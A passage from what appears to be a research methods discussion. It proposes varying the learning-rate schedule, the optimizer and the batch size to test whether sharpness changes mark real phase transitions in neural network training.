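Learning-rate schedules are an especially suspect cause of curvature changes. Repeating the regression transformer run of Hoogland and colleagues at a constant learning rate would show whether the network or the schedule caused the downturn in curvature at around step 20,000. Researchers can also change the rate deliberately in the middle of a stage, as Cohen and colleagues did at step 6,000, and check whether the proposed marker indicates a transition that does not appear in the network's behaviour.

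Experiments should also vary the optimizer, testing momentum on and off and at least one adaptive and one non-adaptive method. With Adam or AdamW, ordinary sharpness is the wrong quantity to compare with the stability limit. Lee and Lee note that the stability analysis for such methods uses a Hessian rescaled by the optimizer's step size for each weight. Studies that base a phase claim on AdamW runs should report both ordinary and rescaled sharpness, since ordinary sharpness can change when the step sizes do.

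Batch size is the remaining setting to vary, ideally up to the full training set, which for modular arithmetic is only a few thousand examples. If the full-batch sharpness curve bends only in the small-batch runs, the random batches are the more likely cause. Switching to full-batch steps partway through training, as Xu and colleagues did, tests this within a single run. Each of these changes can also alter what the network learns and when, so the transition has to be timed separately in each run, using held-out accuracy or another measure of behaviour.
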